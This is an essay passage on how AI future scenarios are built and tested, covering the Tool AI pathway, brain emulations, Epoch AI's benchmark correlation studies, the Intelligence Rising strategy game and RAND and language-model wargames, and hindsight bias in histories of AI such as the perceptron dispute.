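In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published a scenario in which people make that design choice deliberately. Its Tool AI pathway assumes powerful systems that assist people and do not act autonomously. Such a tool might predict how a drug will behave far better than any scientist, but a person would decide which diseases to work on and whether to start a trial.

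This future could come about because people decide they don't need more general AI. Foresight's scenario explores whether tools could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The essay *Keep The Future Human* goes further, claiming that tools could provide almost everything humanity wants from AGI. It is more cautious about safety, saying that people could "probably, in principle" manage them.

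Competition is a more serious problem for the Tool AI pathway than for Drexler's proposal. Drexler argued that services would win customers on their merits, whereas the Tool AI pathway needs companies and governments not to build agents that might earn more or work faster. A company that requires a person to approve every step will usually finish later than a rival that doesn't.

*Keep The Future Human* replies that turning away from AGI would strengthen national security. That is plausible if AGI would be an uncontrollable rival to humanity, as the essay holds, since no country gains by building something it can't control. But a government that believes it could control AGI will not accept that premise, and one such government is enough to start a race.

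To examine this difficulty, Foresight recorded an interview asking Anthony Aguirre, an expert who had contributed to the scenario, to test the scenario's assumptions about incentives and legal liability. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones along the way. Both steps are good ways to handle a path that depends on a choice. The writer of such a scenario should name the event that makes restraint last, such as a treaty, a liability law or a serious accident, so that readers can estimate how likely it is.

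### Brain emulations

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future with a very different kind of AI, called *emulations* or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the combined model on a fast computer. If the model were accurate enough, it would think and behave like that person.

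An em would thus have the same mix of abilities as a human, including the ability to learn a job by doing it. But an employer could copy a good worker thousands of times and run the copies much faster than a biological brain. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a small number of very productive people.

He thought this path likely partly because engineers could copy intelligence without understanding it. He also thought other kinds of AI were advancing slowly. Researchers he asked typically said that their own specialities had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years.

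Ems are already general agents, so competition can't push them to become general. It could stop them from being built, though, if companies first learn enough from the brain, or from elsewhere, to make a cheaper artificial system. Competition could also lead to ems being replaced soon after they are built, since very fast em researchers might design something better. Hanson accepted that the age of ems might last only a year or two by human clocks, although ems would experience it as far longer.

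His order of events now looks unlikely, because companies already sell AI systems that write software and nobody has emulated a human brain. The idea is still useful for checking a set of scenarios. On the Ottawa grid, for example, the organisers left out the row for human-level AI, where ems running at ordinary speed would have belonged.

### How much can one number predict?

Tracking many abilities is useful only if they can change separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has tested how closely these abilities correlate in existing models.

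Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (standard AI tests) ranked the models that had taken them. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across all pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

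A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation in scores. All the main benchmarks had positive weights, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. One general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's mental test scores.

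This is good evidence that a single scale is informative, but part of the pattern may arise because models improve over time. Suppose mathematics and web navigation have nothing in common, but companies work on both, and the best model scores 20 on each test one year, 40 the next and 60 the year after. The scores will be perfectly correlated. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Its second analysis also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which could make models look more alike than they are.

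A strong general factor doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. For example, three generations of AI might score 30, 60 and 90 for programming and 10, 20 and 30 for handling objects. A single overall number predicts both scores perfectly, yet the last system has passed the danger threshold for programming and still can't repair a machine. Epoch AI estimates the score that a model with a given overall index should get on each real benchmark. Scenario writers can likewise use one scale for the pace of progress, as long as they also state how strong they expect each ability to be at each point, as Hobbs and colleagues do.

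Such a profile is only safe to use if developers keep building similar systems. In the remaining variation, Epoch AI's second analysis found a weaker pattern, on the edge of statistical significance, that separated models good at using computers from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness". The five at the other end, including GPT-5, all came from OpenAI. The pattern appears to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on, so different companies can produce different mixes of abilities even at a similar overall level.

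Epoch's analysis gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves results everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay to develop each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. According to the analysis, Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

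In the deep world, a writer can safely raise all the abilities together, and specialised services would struggle to compete with any general model. In the contingent world, a fall in investment would leave AI strong wherever companies had already paid for training and weak elsewhere. A writer describing an AI slowdown would then need to specify which abilities had been profitable enough to improve first. Nobody has settled which world is closer to reality, so a careful set of scenarios would include both.

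Other researchers disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with a 2023 study by Ilić, which found one. It attributes the difference partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover all the relevant abilities. A single scale is harder to defend when it also includes people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch's index to four kinds of skill, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. A single scale is therefore better suited to a scenario about which company is ahead than to one about which jobs AI will take over.

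Even a well-chosen scale has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. The OECD's levels have the same limitation, so the equal totals above show only that an average can hide a difference. A scenario that describes AI as improving "twice as fast" should name the tasks the AI can now do.

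Results from July 2026 show how wide the gaps between AI abilities can still be. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a benchmark on which models work alone for up to weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. On another new benchmark, EBR-bench, models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, and Epoch found little evidence that they learn from experience.

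One board game is limited evidence, and newer models may do better. But if the finding holds more widely, it matters for almost every scenario about work, because people learn much of a job after they start it. An AI system that could do the same would not need separate training for each occupation, and its weakest scores could rise together quickly. Whether and when AI systems gain this ability deserves its own branch point, because it could lead to very different effects on employment in two scenarios with the same pace of progress.

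## What can a strategic game about AI show, and what do its rules leave out?

*AI 2027* specifies what the company, both governments and the AI itself do at every branch point. In a strategic game, different people make these decisions, and none of them knows everything the others are planning. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues that games are well suited to exploring AI's future because the outcome depends on how several powerful organisations respond to one another, and nobody has a complete list of what they might do.

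But the results depend on the designers as well as the players, because the designers write the rules and decide what each move leads to. Intelligence Rising is a good game for studying both influences because its designers have published a description of the rules and a study of 43 games.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Most games have four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet (which owns Google) and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

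Every team has a budget and three scores: soft power (influence), hard power (armed force) and cyber power (the ability to hack others and resist hacking). Each turn starts with negotiation. Each team then chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and decides how to spend its research capacity. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out what happens.

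Suppose a turn begins in 2028 with Alphabet slightly ahead. The American team offers more visas to AI researchers and spends its other action on a trade dispute. The Chinese team publicly proposes a safety treaty while secretly trying to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet assures the American team that safety comes first, then secretly assigns most of its researchers to a more capable system. The facilitator considers both sides' cyber power, rolls a die to decide whether the theft succeeds, and tells only the Chinese team that it did. Everyone else hears about the visas and the treaty proposal.

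The limit of two policy actions restricts how many issues a team can attend to. In this example, the American team has no action left for regulating AI, even if its players think regulation is urgent.

Research follows the technology tree. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each unit of talent a team assigns to a project lets it roll one die. If a team assigns three units and each die succeeds on a 5 or 6, the chance that all three fail is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The team therefore has about a 70% chance of at least one success, which is enough to develop the technology. The chance rises to about 91% if the team assigns six units instead, or tries again with three next turn.

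A team with enough talent and patience can therefore get almost anything on the tree. But if the designers left out brain emulation, no team can develop it, however many dice it rolls. An observer could watch hundreds of such games and learn nothing about whether brain emulation is possible.

Players can try to get around the tree. Avin and colleagues found that some were happy to propose new products or set up new organisations that the research rules didn't cover. For example, a player could use a policy action to open a brain-emulation institute, but the facilitator would then set its chance of success at whatever they thought reasonable.

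The top level of the four-level tree contains AGI, which the game defines as an agent that pursues goals, and Drexler's comprehensive AI services. The designers call both *radically transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system gives the game a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, two would both be safe 49% of the time, and three would all be safe 34% of the time.

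### From free role-play to two lanes

The game had almost no rules when Shahar Avin and two colleagues began testing it in 2017. Players could choose roles from head of government to campaigner and attempt anything. In one session, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in their world, unemployment was 17.1%, a universal basic income kept most people content, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. There was also an AGI, which sources gave a 25% to 75% chance of being safe.

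Any kind of AI could appear in such a game, but its success depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about the world. The sessions also varied so much that the designers struggled to identify patterns.

RAND faced the same trade-off in the 1950s. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how two RAND divisions built rival versions of a Cold War game. In one, the rules fixed both the moves and their consequences, while in the other, players could propose any move and a moderator judged the result.

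In 2019, Intelligence Rising's designers kept the freely worded policy actions but added a technology tree. Each technology a team developed unlocked new products. The tree branched, so teams could take different routes through it.

As the game went on, the number of options overwhelmed many players. Some chose at random, some quickly settled for a target that seemed good enough, and others fixed on one distant technology. The designers blamed this partly on their rules, but suspected that real developers might have similar trouble if AI speeds up research.

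For the online version, which they began testing in 2020, they reduced the tree to two lanes with rising levels. One lane covers AI that works with language and builds models of how the world behaves. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments.

Two lanes are easier to play, and they still allow more variety than a single scale because one company could lead in language while another leads in reinforcement learning. But the lanes build in a judgement about which approaches to AI will succeed. A revival of expert systems can't win, nor can an approach nobody has thought of yet, unless the facilitator allows it. Someone who believes the winners' narrative about today's AI could play many times without encountering anything that challenges it.

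The designers have also changed their minds about what AI research needs most. In 2019 they focused on talent, after watching top researchers gather at the AI company DeepMind. Computing power later came to matter more, and they added a separate rule for it after a participant asked for one. In the online version, they also added formal victory conditions, conditions under which everyone loses, and a list of "concerns", which are harms that follow from particular AI products unless players act.

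### Forty-three games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including AI companies, think tanks and university courses, and usually had 8 to 12 players. About half of all the games took place in Britain. In at least 25 of the 43, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

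The three facilitators who ran the games had all helped design the game and were authors of the study. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form about its main events, but they completed only 17 forms for the 43 games. They also had reports to clients on about a quarter of the games. Each facilitator reviewed his own records and listed what he had learned, and the three then sorted their lists into common themes. The fourth author, who had not run any games, led the process.

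Because so much of this depends on memory, the study mostly describes frequencies in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games". It identifies 12 groups of recurring events, many of which fit into a fairly consistent story.

Early in the game, teams spy on one another and compete for researchers. Companies urge governments to take AI safety seriously, but neglect it themselves until the end. The Chinese government and its company soon act as one. The American government has to bargain with its companies, and sometimes gives them resources in return for autonomous weapons. World stability usually falls from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

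Late in the game, one side often leads in AI while the other leads in cyber power. If the side behind in AI steals the leader's research on the final turn, both may be able to deploy at once. In quite a few games, it attacks the leader instead. Players have used nuclear weapons in a few games, which ended in nuclear war or came close to it. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, and when they did, someone usually cheated.

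No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the arguments for caution and the facilitator almost always offered the choice explicitly. The missing forms weaken this finding less than the others, because the facilitators would probably have remembered an exception.

### Where the patterns come from

The study lists the rules connected with most of its patterns, so a reader can begin to separate the game's influence from the players'.

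| Recurring pattern | What the rules or facilitators contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond too slowly | Unless governments act early, companies race ahead and create problems for them | Government teams struggled to think of inventive policies |
| States build up military and cyber power | High scores count towards winning | Players seemed to find hacking more acceptable than armed force |
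| The US rarely takes full control of AI companies | The US team has to pass extra checks, such as one for opposition in Congress | US teams often formed partnerships with companies |
| A new US president disrupts agreements | A dice roll, adjusted for events, decides an election every two turns | Players decided how the new president would behave |
| Someone breaks an agreement to slow down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to cheat | Usually at least one party did |
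| China's government and company act as one | The rules make them separate teams | Players sat together and planned jointly, though nobody had told them to |

The pattern in the third row is largely due to the facilitators. They believed that Congress and the courts would resist nationalisation, so they made it harder in the game, and American teams rarely achieved it. The belief is reasonable, but the games add almost no evidence for it. They also add almost no evidence for the claim that interruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it, because the facilitator decides how much research capacity a blockade removes.

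The rules made China's government and its company separate teams, so their close partnership was the players' choice. It shows what the players believed about China, but not whether they were right. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and the facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one.

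This weakens one of the study's conclusions. Chinese government teams tended to take AI safety seriously, so games that China won often had fewer safety risks. After watching this for years, the facilitators became more willing to accept China winning a race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. Their view may be sensible, but the evidence for it from the games is mainly Western players' ideas of how Chinese leaders would behave.

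Players also come to the game already knowing about current events. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the facilitators, told Axios in 2025 that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". This match between the game and real events is less impressive because the players and facilitators were already following American politics.

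The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to interpret, because the rules shaped what they could gain from it. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. If the rival will deploy regardless, the chance of a good ending is 50% if the company waits and 35% if it also deploys, since both systems would then have to be safe. If deploying first would stop the rival, deploying gives a 70% chance of a good ending.

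In Intelligence Rising, several teams often deploy on the final turn, and each rolls separately. A team that expected this would do better to wait if it cared only about the fate of the world, but would still deploy if it wanted to win. The final turn also encourages deployment because the team has no later chance to use its system and the players won't have to play through the consequences of a bad result.

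The finding shows that knowing about the dangers was not enough to make these players stop when they were close to winning, but it is not a good estimate of how often real companies would hold back. A designer could learn more by adding several turns after deployment, or by letting teams win only if the world survives, and then checking whether anyone waits.

The safety roll affects what players conclude from the game. Even when teams sign a treaty and everyone keeps to it, the ending usually still depends on a die. The study treats leaving humanity's survival to a dice roll as unacceptable, and the rule conveys real uncertainty about whether developers will make advanced AI safe. But the facilitators chose the rule and judged how safe each system was, so the share of games that ended in catastrophe would not be evidence about the actual risk.

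The authors acknowledge most of these problems. They say that they steer the story, both knowingly and unknowingly, and that they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They also shared lessons with each other throughout the four years, so a pattern that all three report is not three independent observations.

In some military games, a separate group of judges, called a *white cell*, makes the rulings. If two such groups ruled independently on the same moves, their disagreements would show how much of a game's story came from the person in charge. This would take more work. A full-scale war game can take a year to plan, while one facilitator can run Intelligence Rising in an afternoon.

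The games are better evidence that something could happen than of how likely it is. The designers wrote the rules for cyber power and research but were surprised by how often one side led in cyber power and the other in research. A late theft can then turn a race with a clear leader into one where both sides are ready to deploy and each fears the other will go first. This mechanism doesn't depend on the exact dice. A government could look for it by comparing how well its companies guard their systems with how far ahead those systems are.

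### Exercises with a fixed starting point

The AI Futures Project also runs exercises based on *AI 2027*. In one, which a participant describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, players took on assigned characters with influence over AI, and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated it. The exercise assumed that AI would develop as fast as in the published story, but the players could reach other endings.

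The exercise is a useful way to test the branch points in *AI 2027*. For instance, if several groups of players reached an agreement between the United States and China that its authors had thought implausible, the authors would have reason to reconsider. But the exercise starts from a rapid takeoff, so it can't show whether one is likely. A similar race among the players also wouldn't be independent support for *AI 2027*, because its authors drew on earlier exercises to write it.

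Intelligence Rising makes a similar assumption. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly for drama and partly to prepare players for rapid change. Real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than they had predicted.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises fix even more in advance. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American security and a sign that AI is on its way to transforming the world. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion of what the crisis means and how to respond.

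Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one version four times, as described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The participants formed a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and had to recommend a response by the US government.

In Intelligence Rising, the choices of competing teams can lead to a crisis. The RAND exercise starts after the crisis has begun and focuses on one government, which makes its runs easier to compare. If four committees face the same events and all find that they need a way to trace a stolen AI system, the government has good reason to consider developing that capability, however unlikely that crisis is.

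*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities that would improve the government's preparedness, including better monitoring of how advanced AI spreads, earlier warning of biological threats, and stronger counterintelligence. It also suggests "playbooks" for using them.

But when a game starts from a fixed crisis, participants can't discover that a decision two years earlier would have prevented it, or that another country would have accepted a deal before it began. The choice of crisis also influences which needs participants list, since officials who face a biological threat are likely to ask for biological monitoring. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that its centre has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and international partners. If these started from similar crises, agreement among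 the groups would still depend on RAND's choice of where to start.

### Games played by language models

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours. The same people can't replay a five-hour game hundreds of times, and they would remember the earlier games if they did. Computer programs have neither limitation, and they have played war games with fixed moves for decades. Language models can read and write ordinary text, which made it possible to automate games in which players can propose any action.

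Hogan and Brennen built a system called Snow Globe, in which one language model acts as moderator and others play the characters, each with a written description of its outlook. The players state their plans, and the moderator combines them into an account of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the moderator introduce events that no player had planned.

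Snow Globe's first test was an exercise about responding to an AI failure, in which a single model took the place of a group of people. The exercise took under a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small human group.

Their second example was a dispute between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a province. Each leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war no matter what, or a "hawk", told to pursue national goals even if that required starting a war. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, and each move covered a year. Armed conflict broke out in one of the 20 games with two doves, four of those with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of those with two hawks.

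The difference between one war and four could easily be chance, but 14 is clearly more. Hogan and Brennen present this as a sign of realism, since an earlier study had found that language models took too little account of the players' backgrounds. But the test was easy, because the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war. It shows that the models followed their instructions, but a model could do that and still predict a real leader's behavior poorly. Hogan and Brennen themselves warn against trusting the exact frequencies.

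The experiment is also dated. Snow Globe's designers recommended a small model that could run on a gaming laptop, and the leading systems of 2026 are far more capable. Better models would probably write more convincing plans, but those plans could still be unrealistic, and repeating a simulation doesn't correct a mistake that appears in every run. If simulated leaders always retaliate but real leaders sometimes don't, a thousand games will produce a precise estimate that still rests on a false assumption.

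This resembles the problem of having one facilitator for many games, but it can be worse if the same model moderates and plays every role. The players in Intelligence Rising were different people and could object to a ruling. Snow Globe allows a person to replace any player or the moderator, so a researcher could run the Azuristan crisis with several different models and then with human moderators. If the number of wars changed greatly with the moderator, it would provide little evidence about the leaders.

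## How does knowing the outcome distort accounts of how AI developed?

Anyone who writes a scenario or designs a game about AI starts from some account of how the technology developed, and already knows the outcome so far. For example, neural networks had already beaten most rival approaches to AI when the designers of Intelligence Rising chose the two lanes of its technology tree. Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement.

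### Fischhoff's experiments

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One described the start of an 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats.

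Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups and asked them to estimate the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Each of the other four also read a final sentence saying that a different one of these outcomes had happened, so three groups read a false ending.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read no ending gave a Gurkha victory 21%, compared with 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which also used accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and of two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

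The endings also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8, compared with 4.1 for students who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 for students who read no ending.

These results don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about them and may be right to raise the estimate. So in a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, students guessed how other people who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who hadn't.

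Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, for events they believed had happened, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a success from 2021, which found a medium-sized effect among 890 participants, and failures from 2024 and 2025. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so there is little doubt that it exists, but Fischhoff's figures do not reliably show its size in any particular case.

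### Histories that lead to the present

Hindsight bias is a mistake about how likely an outcome was. Historians face a related problem when they decide what to write about, because they are tempted to judge past work by whether it led to the present. They call history written this way *Whig history*, after accounts of England's past as a steady advance towards the liberties the Whig party favoured.

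The two mistakes can occur separately. A historian might think the success of neural networks was a great surprise, yet still cover earlier ideas only in proportion to what they contributed to neural networks. The builders of expert systems would then appear mainly as obstacles, and readers would never learn what they were trying to do or how far they got. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney, who complained that his fellow historians made the existing order seem inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

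Scientists learn this kind of history from their textbooks. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites the historian Thomas Kuhn's observation that authors rewrite textbooks after each scientific revolution. The new books make earlier scientists look as if they had been working on today's problems.

Histories of AI may be especially prone to this distortion because many are by people who took part. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog's survey of more than 40 works on the history of machine learning, found that the popular ones are usually by practitioners, who tend to give too much space to events connected with their own careers. They often know technical details that an outsider would miss, but readers need other sources for approaches the practitioners didn't work on.

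### The symmetry principle

To prevent this distortion, the sociologist of science David Bloor argued in the 1970s that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Under his *symmetry principle*, a historian has to consider evidence, money, politics and prejudice whether the theory people accepted was true or false, rather than using evidence to explain only the true ones, as people often do.

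Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, extended the principle to technology. In their view, a historian can't explain a machine's success just by saying that it worked, because people first had to agree on what the machine was for and what counted as working. The historian has to explain that agreement too.

One objection to the principle is that some methods fail because they do not work. A perpetual motion machine would not run however much money or prestige its builders had, and an account of its failure that left out physics would omit the main cause. Olazaran defends a strict form of the principle, in which technical superiority can't explain why one side won a scientific dispute, because the dispute was about which side was superior. This is a fair warning against crediting people with knowledge they didn't have yet. But a method's real limits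 can affect a dispute before anyone understands them, because experiments will keep failing.

A more modest version avoids the objection by allowing historians to use technical explanations, provided they also look for technical weaknesses on the winning side, and for money and influence on both sides. A dispute about early neural networks is a good test of both versions because the losing side later recovered.

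### The perceptron dispute

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research and Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory presented the press with the *perceptron*, a simple neural network that learned by adjusting the strength, or weight, of its connections. In a computer simulation, it correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

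Researchers who favoured *symbolic AI*, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules, were unimpressed. Two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent years analysing what perceptrons could do and published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

The simplest example of the problem is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up the weights of the active inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It must not fire when both inputs are off and the total is zero, so the threshold can't be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight has to exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves this by detecting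 when both are on and cancelling the signal.

Minsky and Papert proved results of this kind for larger tasks, such as deciding whether a figure is in one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights could do this only if some of its units each took input from many hundreds of points, although the design was meant to combine small pieces of local information.

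They said much less about networks with several adjustable layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that this extension would be sterile, and they called testing this an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that the single-layer machine had only ever been a first step. He added that people are also bad at some of the tasks in the book, such as seeing whether a large number of dots is odd or even. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) agrees that people read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, and that it showed much less than that.

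Olazaran's interviews and documents show that neural network research was already declining when *Perceptrons* came out. Bernard Widrow, who led one of the main groups, had moved to signal processing by the mid-1960s. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, switched to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt, who led a third group, had failed to attract more money well before the book was published. Many of the book's arguments were already circulating by then and may have contributed to the decline, but the book itself appeared too late to have started it. The usual short history reverses this order, saying that Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims, *Perceptrons* exposed them, and the money then went to symbolic AI.

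Olazaran explains its reputation mainly by the rise of symbolic AI. The editors of *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, deliberately left out neural networks. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, backed symbolic AI and could give a project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The Office of Naval Research had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer. By 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, were citing the absence of specific competing theories as evidence for their own. That was weak evidence, since rival researchers had so little money to develop such theories.

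*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes how the official history changed when neural networks revived in the 1980s. In the 1970s, the winning side treated the book *Perceptrons* as the proof that had ended a mistaken approach. Later, the new winners treated it as an unfair attack that had held back the right one. Both accounts make the book seem more decisive than it was.

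The symmetry principle also weakens the claim that Rosenblatt's publicity ruined him. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an equally sensational article about Shakey, the robot that the Stanford Research Institute built after it gave up on neural networks. The article quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied having said it. Charles Rosen, one of Shakey's builders, thought much of the article was rubbish but was pleased with the attention. If such publicity harmed Rosenblatt's project but not Shakey, some other factor must explain the difference.

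But part of that difference was technical, which is a problem for the strict version of the principle. In the 1960s nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Widrow left the field after trouble with his own machines. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Olazaran reports all of this, and his evidence fits a mixed explanation better than a purely social one. The training problem and poor hardware explain why the work stalled, while funding and prestige help explain why so many people thought the approach had no future.

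Some of this evidence may reflect hindsight, because Olazaran interviewed researchers in the United States in 1989, when neural networks were popular again. Widrow recalled that by the time he saw *Perceptrons*, his group had already gone far beyond the networks in it. He may have been right, but the study of Nixon's trips shows how easily such memories shift. Block's reply is better evidence of what the losing side thought, because he published it before anyone knew that neural networks would regain popularity.

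### How the distortion enters scenarios

A scenario can contain a winners' narrative even if it never mentions the past. The distortion can come from the data behind a trend, the order of inventions in a technology tree, the choice of historical comparisons or the cast of characters.

Suppose ten AI methods each score 50 on a test. Five years later, two of them have reached 90, while the other eight stopped at 55 and lost their funding. An analyst who plots only the methods still in use will find a gain of 40 points, but the average gain for all ten was 12. A scenario writer who has a new method improve by 40 points in five years has assumed that it will be one of the successful ones.

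Forecasting from only the most successful AI method could have misled someone in the mid-1980s. According to Papert, expert systems had won more fame and fortune than any other product of symbolic AI. A writer who extrapolated from their progress, and ignored neural networks because they had achieved little since the 1960s, would have left out the approach that later replaced expert systems. A successful method's past progress can still be a good guide to how that method will improve over the next year or two.

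Technology trees hide the failures differently. Fischhoff compares reasoning back from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which can conceal the places where someone starting at the entrance would have got lost. A designer who starts from today's language models might work back to *backpropagation*, the standard method for training networks with several layers, and then to the perceptron. Each link is reasonable, but the resulting tree shows only one path and leaves out the approaches that failed.

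In 1969 researchers didn't know whether the next technology on that path existed, and Minsky and Papert guessed that it didn't. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog point out that backpropagation now looks like a simple use of a very old rule from calculus, yet the field seems to have taken decades to realise how much it mattered. Players of Intelligence Rising know that the next technology on the technology tree exists, while real researchers have to decide whether there is one, so a game of this kind will tend to make progress look steadier than it is.

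The designer may also leave out approaches that people once had good reason to take. Rosenblatt built his perceptron as a special-purpose machine, which was more efficient at the time than running it on a general-purpose computer. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog suggest that if this had remained true, researchers could have faced different problems and worked in different ways.

Historical comparisons are misleading when they all come from technologies that succeeded. Papert, for example, defends some romanticism in AI by recalling the Wright brothers. He says it is hard to respect critics who complained that a short hop on a beach did not prove that air transport would be useful. But those critics look foolish because aeroplanes worked. Rosenblatt's demonstration with the squares was similarly limited. A writer could have used it as a perfect example of hype in 1975, and could use it today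 to show that the critics lacked vision.

Knowing the outcome also distorts the OECD's scenarios for 2030, though to a lesser degree. The OECD compares even the slower scenarios with technologies, such as airliners and antibiotics, that had already changed the world before progress slowed. A fuller set of comparisons would include a failure, such as the nuclear reactor that Shell gave up on.

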